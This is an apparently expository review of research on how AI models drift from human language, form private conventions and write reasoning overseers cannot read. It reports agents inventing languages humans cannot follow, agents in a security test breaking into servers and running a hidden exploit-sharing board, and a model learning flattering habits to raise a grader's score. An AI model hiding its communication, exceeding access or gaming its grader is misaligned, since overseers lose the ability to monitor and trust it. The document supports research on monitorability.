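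Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a shared way of seeing things to build on, which two copies of a model have but a person and a model may lack. On their account, the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair rather than to either member. The result casts doubt on using a weaker model related to the writer as a stand-in for people. A developer who tested the humanlike prompt only on copies of GPT-5 would have seen short, natural-looking descriptions and nearly perfect scores, with no sign that people did much worse.

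However, the mixed pairs' score combines turns in which people described the figures with turns in which GPT-5 did, so it doesn't isolate how well people understood the model's descriptions. Nobody asked people to identify the figures from the late descriptions that two copies of the model had worked out together, either. The 56-word geometric ones may well be tedious but clear. Model pairs also don't always succeed. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues (2026) with pictures of baskets, in which one partner was the director throughout and pairs of models became less accurate over time.

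### Speakers trained in simulated games

A model can also learn to form conventions that people understand, even if it practises only with another model. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker to describe one of four pictures to a listener over 20 turns, with each picture coming up five times. Both were versions of Gemma 3 12B, Google's open-weights model. The speaker saw the earlier turns before each description. Training changed the speaker's weights, but the names for particular pictures still had to form during each game.

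For every turn in the simulated games, the speaker wrote four descriptions and the listener guessed from each. The researchers marked the shortest description that led to a correct guess as better than every longer one and every failed one. Suppose the four were "man with a red bike by a wall", "man with bike", "red bike" and "bike", and only "bike" failed. "Red bike" would be marked as better than the other three. Training made the speaker more likely to write descriptions like those marked as better.

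They then recruited people as listeners, 65 for photographs and 60 for tangrams. Over a game, messages about photographs became 41% shorter while listeners' success rose by about 16%. For tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to this speaker than to the untrained or differently trained speakers.

Both parts of the preference, success and brevity, mattered. When Vaduguru and colleagues preferred successful descriptions regardless of length, people understood the speaker even better, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% over the game. When they preferred short descriptions regardless of success, a GPT-5-mini listener identified the speaker's photograph little better than chance. With the full preference, the results for GPT-5-mini, which had played no part in the training, followed the same trends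 as people's. So did the original training listener's results, which the researchers tested on tangrams.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if training with a single listener always produced a private code. Several features of the design probably helped, though the researchers did not remove them one at a time to find out:

- The listener did not learn along with the speaker. Before the games, Vaduguru and colleagues had trained it on descriptions that people had written, and it stayed fixed from then on.
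- The training had little room to discover anything strange. All the descriptions came from the speaker as it was before the training, and it chose each word from the likeliest options making up 95% of the probability. The oddest continuations could never appear, let alone win. The researchers also collected the descriptions only once, so the trained speaker never got to build on an oddity that had paid off.
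- A restraint kept the speaker near its starting point. Their method, Identity Preference Optimization, aims to raise the preferred description's log probability relative to the rejected one by a fixed margin, 1/(2β), and penalizes going beyond it as well as falling short. A larger β therefore means a smaller change. They chose 0.3 from four values between 0.1 and 0.4, according to which worked best with the listener.
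- The reward for brevity mostly removed words. The speaker dropped articles and prepositions before nouns and verbs, as people do, and the words that remained were ordinary English.

Every human listener was a matcher who was present from the first turn and saw the right answer after each guess, so nobody played the late overhearer who gets only the final two-word message. The habit of shortening names that a partner already knows carried over from the model listener to people, rather than any particular name. Legibility training needs a stronger kind of transfer, because a reader of a finished proof has usually had no earlier conversation with the prover.

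The contrast with GPT-5 is also confounded, because the tasks differed. Vaduguru and colleagues' model was always the speaker, and its listeners chose among four pictures. GPT-5 had to listen as well, and its partners had to distinguish ten figures that all looked roughly like people. But GPT-5 had no training for this game, and the prompt that made it brief specified a style but included no listener feedback on which short descriptions worked.

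### Learning to shorten from television scripts

A developer can train a model on conventions taken from people instead of using a model listener. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, searched 2,000 television scripts for cases where a character mentions something at length and a later line refers to it more briefly. They trained two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer the brief form for the later mention. The models also learned to write a special marker just before referring to something for a second time.

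Roughly half of the training examples taught the reverse, requiring the model to prefer the full description for a first mention over the short form that the script used later. Without these examples, a model could learn to use short names before the reader can know what they refer to. Vaduguru and colleagues' listeners failed when a first description was too short, which guarded against this problem, but a training reader that already knows a shorthand would not fail in that way.

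Hua and colleagues tested the models with a game played in words. The speaker described one of four household objects without naming it, so a dustpan might be "the flat thing with a handle that you sweep into". Over six repetitions, the trained Gemma cut its messages from 42 characters to 31 and the trained Llama from 48 to 42, while accuracy rose. People got down to 17 characters. The untrained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often wrote longer messages as the game went on and kept changing their wording. Prompting didn't fix this, but about a year after those models came out, a prompt was enough to make GPT-5 brief.

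The listener in these tests was another model, GPT-4o-mini. A pilot study had found that it performed about as well as human listeners, but the experiment gives no direct evidence that people understood the trained models better. A second test, in which the models completed answers based on official documents, also lacks such evidence, because a model judged the answers and considered only how concise the wording was. The trained Gemma used the more concise expression in 121 cases and the original Gemma did in 45, with most of the rest tied.

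### Agents that stop writing English

All these games ended in recognisable English, but *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which recognisable English disappeared. GlossoGen is a platform on which language-model agents have to communicate to complete a task. In the main task, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru has fallen ill on Earth. A stranger can see its symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, and a doctor on the phone knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The patient gets worse the longer they take to communicate, and the agents repeat the task over many rounds. Another task is a spot-the-difference game.

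Over the rounds, the agents' messages moved so far from English that people couldn't understand them. In one example from *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), an instruction that began as a full English sentence shrank to "@D8fB", which the other agent understood and acted on. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide them.

This happened only when the agents ran on strong models, were under pressure to be efficient, and had what Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call a postmortem, a stage between rounds in which they could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions. In the prover-verifier game, Kirchner and colleagues did not reward short solutions, and their prover and verifier could not confer. On this evidence, a prover and verifier are unlikely to abandon English in the same way, although a developer who penalizes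 length would add one of the missing conditions.

Models too weak to invent a language could still learn an existing one, and new agents picked it up just from seeing others use it. This is a problem for legibility training, because the weaker models came to understand messages that people could not. However, these models had seen the language in use, so a weaker model that reads a message without any history is still a better stand-in for a person who does the same.

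Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call the results languages because they are compositional, meaning that the parts of a message contribute to its meaning, and because agents could form new words from existing parts. Those properties distinguish them from a list of arbitrary code words. Chess notation also has parts that combine in regular ways, and people can understand "Nf3" once somebody explains that it means the knight moves to the square f3. People may also be able to learn to read agents' messages that they can't read on sight, and the agents' postmortems would give them a good start.

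Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by three of the researchers, also mentions a case outside the laboratory. During a security test, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and set up a hidden message board where they developed shorthands for sharing exploits. The post treats this as a single data point, which seems right because nobody controlled the conditions.

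### The simulated towns

In September 2026, news reports made the more dramatic claim that AI agents had developed a secret language, as in Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). The New York company Emergence had placed ten agents in each of eight simulated towns for 16 days. Seven towns each used a different model, and the eighth used a mixture. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that the share of messages the researchers couldn't understand reached nearly 55% in the Gemini town and nearly 50% in the GPT town, but stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns for almost the whole period.

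The published examples don't support the claim of a secret language. In the mixed town, "cold read" came to mean a check by somebody with no stake in the outcome. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) points out that a reader who knows this can understand even a Claude agent's remark that a paper "ate three cold hands", meaning that it had survived three independent reviews. The article calls this compression rather than a cipher. It also notes that Emergence analysed its own simulation and had not yet released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check how the company decided that a message was unintelligible.

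The percentages are therefore weak evidence about partner-specific conventions. A researcher who reads a message without context may not understand it because it is badly written or because it relies on an earlier conversation, and the reports don't separate the two. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) reports that linguists who studied the agents found they used less slang and jargon when different models took part. That would fit the idea that copies of one model develop shared habits more easily, but only one town mixed models, and the phrase "cold read" caught on there.

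### A frozen reader with a memory

A reader with frozen weights, like Vaduguru and colleagues' listener, can still adapt to the writer as it reads. If a training reader sees ten of a writer's solutions in a row, with the right answers, it can work out from the first nine what an unexplained abbreviation in the tenth stands for. Training then rewards the writer for using the abbreviation.

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier scored each solution on its own, so a habit could not pass from one solution to the next in this way. A writer can still introduce a shorthand within a single text, but then every reader has the explanation. For example, if a proof begins by letting n stand for the number of books, any reader knows what n means from that line on. The risk is greater for agents that work together for hours, because their explanations may be thousands of messages back, or in a discussion that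 the human reader never opens. Somebody who joins at that point is in the position of Schober and Clark's late overhearers. Schmidt Sciences similarly points out in a post that people can't take over from an agent halfway through a task if they can't understand what the agents have written so far.

People avoid this problem by going back to longer descriptions with a new partner. A model can do so only if it has learned to notice that the reader is new, and rewards from a single reader who has seen everything don't train it to notice this. Reinforcement learning can also fix the shorthand in the model's weights, so that the model uses it even in its first message to a new reader.

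## Drift away from human language during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can move a model's writing away from human usage even if no person or model reads that writing to decide the reward. Researchers call this language drift. It is easy to mistake for a partner-specific convention, because both produce text that the model seems able to use but outsiders struggle to understand. Two of the findings below involve a partner, meaning another model whose response to the text affected the reward. They are a picture-describing game from 2020 and some habits of presentation in a Claude model from 2026. The other findings come from training that scored only the final answer, or from commercial models whose rewards are not public.

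### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained speaker networks to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener network could pick it out. The speaker and listener each gained a point for a correct choice and lost one for a wrong choice. The scenes show two children, Mike and Jenny, and each came with about six captions written by people. Most of the speakers learned to write captions from these examples, before or while learning the game.

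Lazaridou and colleagues divide the drift they saw into structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. For example, one speaker described a scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Semantic drift leaves the grammar intact but changes what words refer to, as when another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground.

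In pragmatic drift, the sentence is fluent and true, but the listener gets information from it that a person wouldn't. In one game, the speaker described one of two scenes by writing "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess which one was meant, but the listener that had trained with this speaker picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had come to mean something extra to this pair, such as that the hat was yellow or the picture was darker.

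An ordinary language model can detect structural drift because it gives ungrammatical sentences a very low probability. A captioning model that sees the picture can detect much semantic drift in the same way. Neither model would give "Mike has a hat" a low probability. To measure pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues subtract people's success from the training listener's. This difference is a cross-play gap with people as the other partners.

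### Letting the reward choose the sentence

They collected about 400 human judgements for each speaker. The table gives the results for pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would be right half the time.

| How the speaker learned | Success with training listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a language from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Learned captions, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Learned captions, then trained on the reward | 82% | 62% |
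| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Trained on captions and the reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Reward chose among captions, "product of experts" | 92% | 81% |
| Reward chose among captions, "noisy channel" | 83% | 86% |

Whenever the reward could change how the speaker wrote, people understood the speaker less well than they understood a captioning model that had never played the game. The KL penalty recovered less than half of the lost comprehension. The speaker with the highest training score was the one that people could not understand at all.

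In the last two rows, the captioning model's weights stayed fixed. It wrote 20 candidate sentences about the target scene, and the reward trained a separate part of the speaker to choose one. This could hardly harm the grammar, because every sentence came from a model trained only on human captions. The reward could still teach the speaker to mention whatever distinguishes the two scenes, which captions alone don't teach.

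The noisy-channel version scores each sentence s as

score(s) ∝ P(target | s, both scenes) · P(s | target)

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to choose the target after reading s, and the second is how natural s is as a caption for the target. Suppose Jenny wears a hat in both scenes, but a funny one only in the target. With invented numbers, "Jenny is wearing a hat" might score 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and "Jenny is wearing a funny hat" 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the speaker chooses the more specific sentence.

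The product-of-experts version compares sentences with a single blend of both scenes. The noisy channel compares each sentence with each scene separately, as a listener would. Comparing them separately probably left less room for arbitrary pairings between scenes and sentences, which would explain why the noisy channel did worse with the training listener and better with people. Both versions depend on the captioning model to produce a suitable sentence. Lazaridou and colleagues expected this to be a problem for general-purpose language models, whose samples might not fit the situation at all.

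The listener also affected how well people understood the speaker. In the experiments above, the listener learned along with the speaker. Lazaridou and colleagues also tried rewarding the speaker with a frozen listener, trained beforehand on human captions that distinguished the scenes. People's success rose from 81% to 86% with the product-of-experts speaker and from 69% to 75% with the KL-penalised speaker. It hardly changed with the noisy-channel speaker (86% to 87%) and fell from 71% to 68% with the speaker trained on captions and the reward together, so freezing the listener did not always help. Vaduguru and colleagues' later speaker, which people understood better after training, also had a frozen listener and learned from choices among its own sentences.

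### Human sentences with a private meaning

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift can occur by itself. They let a product-of-experts speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. They then let the training change more of the two networks.

| What changed besides the choice of caption | Success with training listener | Success with people |
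|---|---|---|
| Nothing in either network's image recognition | 88% | 92% |
| The speaker's image recognition | 92% | 90% |
| Both networks' image recognition | 96% | 88% |

As the pair became better at understanding each other, people understood the speaker less well. A four-point fall is modest with a few hundred judgements per speaker, but the training listener improved by eight points, and the messages were all human sentences. This is unusually direct evidence that a partner-specific convention can form within ordinary language when both speaker and listener learn. The networks were tiny by current standards, and a message only had to identify one of two pictures.

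### Drift without a reader

Developers often train reasoning models without a listener. A program compares the final answer with a known correct one and gives no separate reward for the chain of thought. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR). The unintelligible solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' study came from training that rewarded only correctness. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask when RLVR changes a model's language.

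They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E_x[ KL( P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where x is a problem, and P_human and π give the probability of each possible chain of thought and answer. Nobody knows P_human, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as a fixed but unknown point. The usual KL penalty has the two distributions the other way round, with the trained model first. The order makes a large difference. This version becomes large when the model hardly ever writes something that people would write, and it barely registers occasional nonsense.

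Suppose a problem has two clear solutions, and people would write each half the time. A model that writes the first 99.99% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time has a drift of 3.9, although everything it writes is plain English. A model that writes each solution 45% of the time and gibberish the remaining 10% has a drift of only 0.11. Drift in this sense is therefore quite different from how hard most people would find the text to read.

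### What the theorems establish

Sullivan and Koller first prove that if only correct answers are rewarded, drift can grow without limit, whatever the starting model, while the average reward never falls. For each problem, they take the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write and attach the best answer to it. They then construct models that write this text more and more often, which doesn't lower the reward because it depends only on the answer.

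Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the reward allows drift without causing it. Their proof treats any sequence of models whose average reward never falls as a training run, without specifying a learning algorithm, so it does not show what a real training run will do. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) which suggests that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. The measured drift could also grow without limit even if the models never produced strange text. This would happen if they settled ever more firmly on the clearest human solution, because they would then give every other human solution almost no probability.

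The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of example texts. Drift has a finite limit in this case, because the model can't move arbitrarily far from human language while still imitating the examples at least as well as it did at the start. Sullivan and Koller assume that the source of the examples gives every possible text a nonzero probability. The limit can still be enormous, and it depends partly on how far the examples are from human usage, so a model trained on peculiar examples can drift very far.

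The paper's third theorem is that, whatever the cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher reward. The paper suggests that developers therefore can't keep reasoning readable at the frontier without giving up performance, but this goes well beyond the proof. The highest reward comes from always giving the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift by definition, however readable its reasoning is.

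In a hypothetical example, people get a problem right 90% of the time, and one wrong answer is common. A model writes the same reasoning as people, in the same proportions, and differs only in how often it then gives the right answer.

| Chance of the right answer | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

The last step nearly triples the drift and raises the reward by about a thousandth. None of this involves an odd word.

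Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift may lie entirely in the answers, but they still count it as language drift. They argue that human reasoning leads to wrong answers on problems people usually get wrong, so a model that writes such reasoning and then gives the right answer is no longer using the words in their original sense. That would be a problem for anyone who relies on the reasoning to understand the answer. But the model could also write a better argument in plain English, one that people rarely think of. The definition counts this as drift too, even though readers would want such an argument.

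Readability may well reduce performance in practice. Sullivan and Koller point to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, whose developers found that keeping its reasoning to one language made the reasoning easier to read but the model somewhat less successful. The theorem does not determine how much a given gain in readability lowers performance, so this has to be measured. Sullivan and Koller plan experiments on it but have not yet reported any.

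### Can models from different runs read one another?

Sullivan and Koller's experiment used three small models that had not been trained to follow instructions: Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, Google's Gemma 3 1B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B. They trained each model on grade-school mathematics in two ways, by reinforcement learning on correct answers and by imitation of worked solutions. They repeated each kind of training with five random seeds, which determine chance events such as which solutions a model tries, for a total of 30 runs.

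To measure readability, they cut each chain of thought off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Another model then guessed the writer's answer without seeing the problem. A guess counted if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The readers were three small instruction-trained models in one test and the four sister runs in the other. The sister runs had the same starting model and kind of training but a different seed.

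The table shows how readability after reinforcement learning differed from readability after imitation. Each figure is the area between two curves, so its sign is easier to interpret than its size. A negative figure means reinforcement learning made the text harder to use.

| Readers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three instruction-trained models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, with writers of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
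| Sister runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, with runs of similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Llama and Gemma runs that differed only in their seed were worse at reading one another after reinforcement learning than after imitation, while Qwen runs were better at it. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the Llama and Gemma runs each drifted in their own direction, and warn that a model may be unable to monitor another's reasoning even if both were trained on the same tasks.

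They attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Before training, Qwen often solved the problem but then kept inventing more questions, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve almost none of the problems and had to find a method. This explanation is plausible, but there were only three models and one set of problems, and Qwen differed from the other two in many ways besides its initial ability.

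This finding comes closest to showing partner-specific conventions, since the readers were as similar to the writer as possible, but it is still weak evidence for them. The Llama and Gemma texts were also harder for the instruction-trained models, by a larger margin than for the sister runs, as would be expected if the texts were less clear to everyone. The runs trained by imitation had all copied the same worked solutions, so they would be expected to share a style. A stronger test would compare how well a run and its sister runs guess from that run's reasoning.

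The reward involved no outside reader, but the model is itself a reader of its chain of thought, because it uses the text to reach an answer. Sullivan and Koller tested this by substituting reasoning about a different problem, and every run then gave its original answer a lower probability. During training, the way the model writes its reasoning changes together with the way it uses that reasoning, much like the speaker and listener in Lazaridou and colleagues' work. A model could therefore form a convention with itself, though the experiment doesn't show that any did.

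The drifted texts were not very strange either. In one problem, John takes a newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. A Llama model trained with reinforcement learning wrote that "the total cost of the dog" was $100, and only at the end called the discounted price the cost of the grooming. In another solution, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" instead of "25 - 2 = 23". These are mistakes, but a person can immediately tell what was meant.

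### Illegible reasoning in larger models

Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported much stranger text from larger models. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found passages that looked like nonsense inside otherwise valid reasoning, and models did considerably worse when he removed them. That would suggest that the passages carried information the models that wrote them could use.

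Part of this evidence no longer holds. Jose ran DeepSeek-R1 on 100 difficult science questions through Targon, a company that hosts AI models, and had GPT-4o score how illegible each chain of thought was. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of the experiment with the same code but a different host, Novita.

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
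| Scores of 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

With Novita, the gibberish vanished and the answers improved. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, 78% of answers were incorrect with Targon and 48% with Novita. Targon was most likely running the model badly, which would make the worst passages a malfunction rather than something the model had learned.

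Jose accepted this in a reply and conceded that some of the paper's claims lack good evidence. He still defends the finding that models make some use of illegible text, and thinks the results for Alibaba's Qwen models may depend less on the host. He points out that illegible reasoning could help a model, but less than clear reasoning would have. In a further test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, he found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness.

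Developers have also reported hard-to-read reasoning in their own models, where a faulty hosting provider can't be the cause. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes the model's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models, full of jargon and in rare cases almost completely illegible. A judge model reviewed about 2,900 test sessions for each model and rated Mythos 5's reasoning clearly less legible than that of three earlier Claude models. According to *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, the system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 reports some further increase in hard-to-read reasoning, but mostly compressed reasoning that people can still work out.

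The most extreme case came from a card puzzle that Anthropic used in training. Near the end of training, Mythos 5's long attempts began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. The published extract joins cards and words with hyphens and arrows, interrupted by rows of skull emojis, a German curse and a long scream. Readers can still decode parts of it. The game looks like a version of FreeCell solitaire, "celled" seems to mean "moved to a free cell", and many of the arrows apparently show which move depends on which.

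Anthropic found such text in only a few training tasks with very long reasoning, and the model typically returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. That fits the idea that language drifts where nobody scores it. A convention shared with another reader is an unlikely explanation, because the strangest text was in the model's own reasoning and it wrote more normally for others.

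### A private language or rough notes?

*The unintelligibility is ours*, another LessWrong post, argues that most odd-looking reasoning imitates human shorthand. Its author gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals. DeepSeek had penalised long reasoning when training the model. As each chain of thought went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and abbreviated the animals' names.

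The model's abbreviations often didn't save tokens, which is evidence that it wasn't inventing a more efficient code. Common words have their own tokens, so "Dog" is one token while "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens with abbreviations and 89 with the words written out. The model also used occasional Chinese words, and at least once it wrote the wrong character, a homophone of the right one. People who type Chinese phonetically make that mistake easily, so the model presumably learned it from text they had typed.

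On this view, the reasoning is unfamiliar in the way a stranger's notes are. The argument is persuasive for DeepSeek V3.2, but it is mainly an argument against the idea that the model has invented a new, efficient language. As commenters on the post pointed out, words can also drift in meaning without becoming shorter or more efficient.

Their main example was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, which wrote phrases that even a hurried person would not write, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The post's author suggested that the public sees perhaps the strangest one in a thousand of such texts. A commenter replied that in some tests, o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web pages do. The author then agreed that the odd words are very common but maintained that the published examples are selected. Cherry-picking therefore does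 not explain o3's odd vocabulary.

Words that appear often in a model's reasoning may still be meaningless. One commenter who had worked on the research said that most of the repetition appeared only after a later stage of safety training, in which o3 imitated examples of reasoning. The commenter said reinforcement learning had already given some words new meanings before that stage, but without the endless repetition. If this is right, the repeated words were probably a side effect that didn't help the model, and the shifts in meaning are more likely to be real drift. It would also mean that imitation made the reasoning harder to read, which is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's finite limit.

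Jose found that models do worse without the odd passages. This doesn't settle the question either, because removing a passage leaves the model with text unlike anything it would normally continue from, and that alone could lower its score.

Outsiders can't tell by comparing companies' models whether training only on correct answers makes reasoning strange, because they don't know what each company rewarded. The person who repeated Jose's experiment argued in the comments that o3's reasoning is far stranger than that of any other company's model, including more capable ones, and that strangeness therefore can't be the inevitable result of training on correct answers. Others replied that those companies may have trained the reasoning directly, deliberately or not. In some of Anthropic's training, for example, graders accidentally had access to the reasoning.

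Text that people can't read may be clear to many models. Sullivan and Koller mention an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues (2026) used only prompts to get models to compress text into a form that language models could still use but people couldn't follow. Such text fails with held-out human readers but works with held-out models, so a person's confusion doesn't show that only a single partner understands it.

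### "Claudish"

People have also complained about the text that coding agents write for their users, in a style they call "Claudish" after Anthropic's Claude. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Anthropic's pilot users found Mythos 5's writing dense and hard to follow in places. The LessWrong post *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors* traces the oddity to Claude's tendency to describe abstract relations as if they were characters acting on one another.

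In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared nine models' language with human writing. They found that frontier models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, inanimate subjects, and clauses that omit "that", as in "the file the test changed". The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations and varied between models.

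According to the Physics arXiv Blog's *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (2026), the researchers blame the drift on training for mathematics, code and reasoning, which they think favours dense information over successful communication. In one of their tests, a length penalty alone moved a model away from humanlike language. A length penalty involves no reader, so this kind of style can develop without a partner.

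Others think that Claudish is mostly unfamiliar. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a Claudish-to-English translator, says in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* that many of its expressions, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", come from existing technical fields. Claude stands out for how often it uses them and how tightly it packs them together. Readers who get used to the style can understand it immediately, and Deng has started to use expressions like "byte-identical" himself.

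A style that several coding agents share and that people pick up from normal use is more like professional jargon than a code between two partners. Someone who has never used a coding agent but has to act on what one has written would still struggle to understand it. More practice or a plainer style would solve that reader's problem, but neither would help much if the meaning depended on the history of one particular writer and reader.

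### Habits formed for a grader

Anthropic also describes some habits that do seem to come from basing part of the reward on a reader's judgment. In part of Mythos 5's coding training, another model graded its behavior. In a somewhat different version of Mythos 5, researchers found internal signs that the model represented that it would be graded, though it almost never wrote this down. These signs became more common during training, mainly in tasks where Anthropic thought the grader was easy to exploit.

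To test whether this affected the model's writing, Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on a plain prompt about writing code with its activity on prompts that also mentioned a grader, then suppressed the difference while the model worked. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. It also earned less reward for its behaviour. The code changed little, and Anthropic describes the effects as mostly superficial.

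Here a model learned to write to suit the particular reader that scored it, and Anthropic says the resulting habits are not obviously desirable. Anyone can understand a sentence about following instructions, so the habits aren't a private code. They are closer to flattery, which raises a grader's score without making the work easier to check. The habits became less common when researchers made the training prompts look more like real use, so users probably see less of them than the grader did. Anthropic's account includes no comparison with a second grader, which would help show whether the habits appealed to one model's quirks or would have impressed most graders.

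## Testing whether a trained message is clear to other readers

Researchers can check whether a text suits only its first reader by giving it to a second reader and measuring what each gets from it. They can record how well a weak model does with the text, have a grading model rate its readability, or test how accurately and quickly people can use it. A text can do well on any one of these measures and still fail the people who depend on it.

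### How much a text helps a weak reader

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 reasoning traces (complete chains of thought) from 12 open models working on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from law school admission tests (LSAT). They cut each trace off at every third sentence and gave each opening portion to two much smaller models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which tried to finish the problem. They counted only traces that had led to a correct answer.

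Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the weak readers' average accuracy over the whole length of the text:

U = (1/|X|) · Σ μ(x)

The sum runs over a grid X of cut-off points (2%, 4% and so on up to 100%), and μ(x) is the share of problems that the weak readers solve after seeing the first x% of the steps. With only four cut-offs, for example, U would be 57.5% if the readers solved 30%, 40%, 70% and 90% of the problems. It would be only 40% if they solved 20% at each of the first three cut-offs and 100% at the last, even though they would solve more problems with the complete text. The measure therefore favours texts that help all the way through.

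The table shows four of the 12 models on MATH. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, was the most accurate of the 12 (81% across the three sets of problems) but came eleventh overall. The last column leaves out opening portions of traces that already contain the answer.

| Model | Own accuracy | Average tokens | U (rank) | U before the answer appears (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 34.7% (11) | 29.9% (12) |
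| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60.0% (1) | 43.1% (6) |
| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 34.2% (12) | 34.6% (10) |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 57.7% (2) | 58.0% (1) |

Across all models and problems, transfer utility had a rank correlation of −0.39 with accuracy and 0.68 with length. Roytburg and colleagues argue that transfer utility measures more than length, because the ranking changed only moderately when they removed the effect of length (a correlation of 0.73 with the original). But on MATH alone that correlation was 0.41, so much of the mathematics ranking may reflect how much each model wrote.

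Another weakness is that a reader can succeed by copying an answer without following any of the reasoning, as Kimi's fall from first to sixth illustrates. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, examined this with three writers and four weaker readers. When the readers had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, 94.5% of first correct answers came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. When the readers could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the readers differed before seeing any of the text, so their success also depended on what they knew.

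Finishing a solution is also a different task from checking it, which is what a verifier does. Roytburg and colleagues had another model plant errors in correct traces and asked weak models to spot the faulty ones. On MATH, a small Phi model did this better when the writer had higher transfer utility (a rank correlation of 0.85). For Llama 3.2 1B the correlation was −0.61, and its judgements were worse than guessing. On the science questions, no clear relation remained after the researchers allowed for length.

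### Agreement about text written for neither reader

The rank correlation between the two main readers averaged about 0.90, with 0.80 on MATH, 0.96 on GPQA and 0.93 on LSAT. A third small reader, OLMo-3-7B, gave similar rankings, and so did several much stronger ones.

All of this agreement is on text that was not written for any of these readers. Once one reader supplies the reward, training favors whatever raises that reader's score, including features that were too rare to affect the original ranking. Similarly, two examiners might rank ordinary essays almost identically, but a student coached on the habits of one could still do badly with the other. A correlation of 0.90 before the coaching does not show how far the examiners' scores would differ after it.

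Writers and readers from the same model family may already share some conventions. When Roytburg and colleagues replaced Phi with a larger reader from Alibaba's Qwen family, transfer utility on MATH rose by 33 percentage points for the four writers built on Qwen models and by 24 for the other eight. The Qwen-based writers moved up two places on average. The effect was smaller on the other problems, but it arose without any reward for suiting a Qwen reader, so training with one could strengthen it.

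### Readability scores

A grading model can assess text even when nobody knows the right answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons et al., 2025) uses a grading prompt in which the person trying to follow the reasoning also wrote the original request. Reasoning in another language can score zero for legibility and still get full marks for coverage. Neither score depends on the quality of the reasoning or on whether it matches the final answer.

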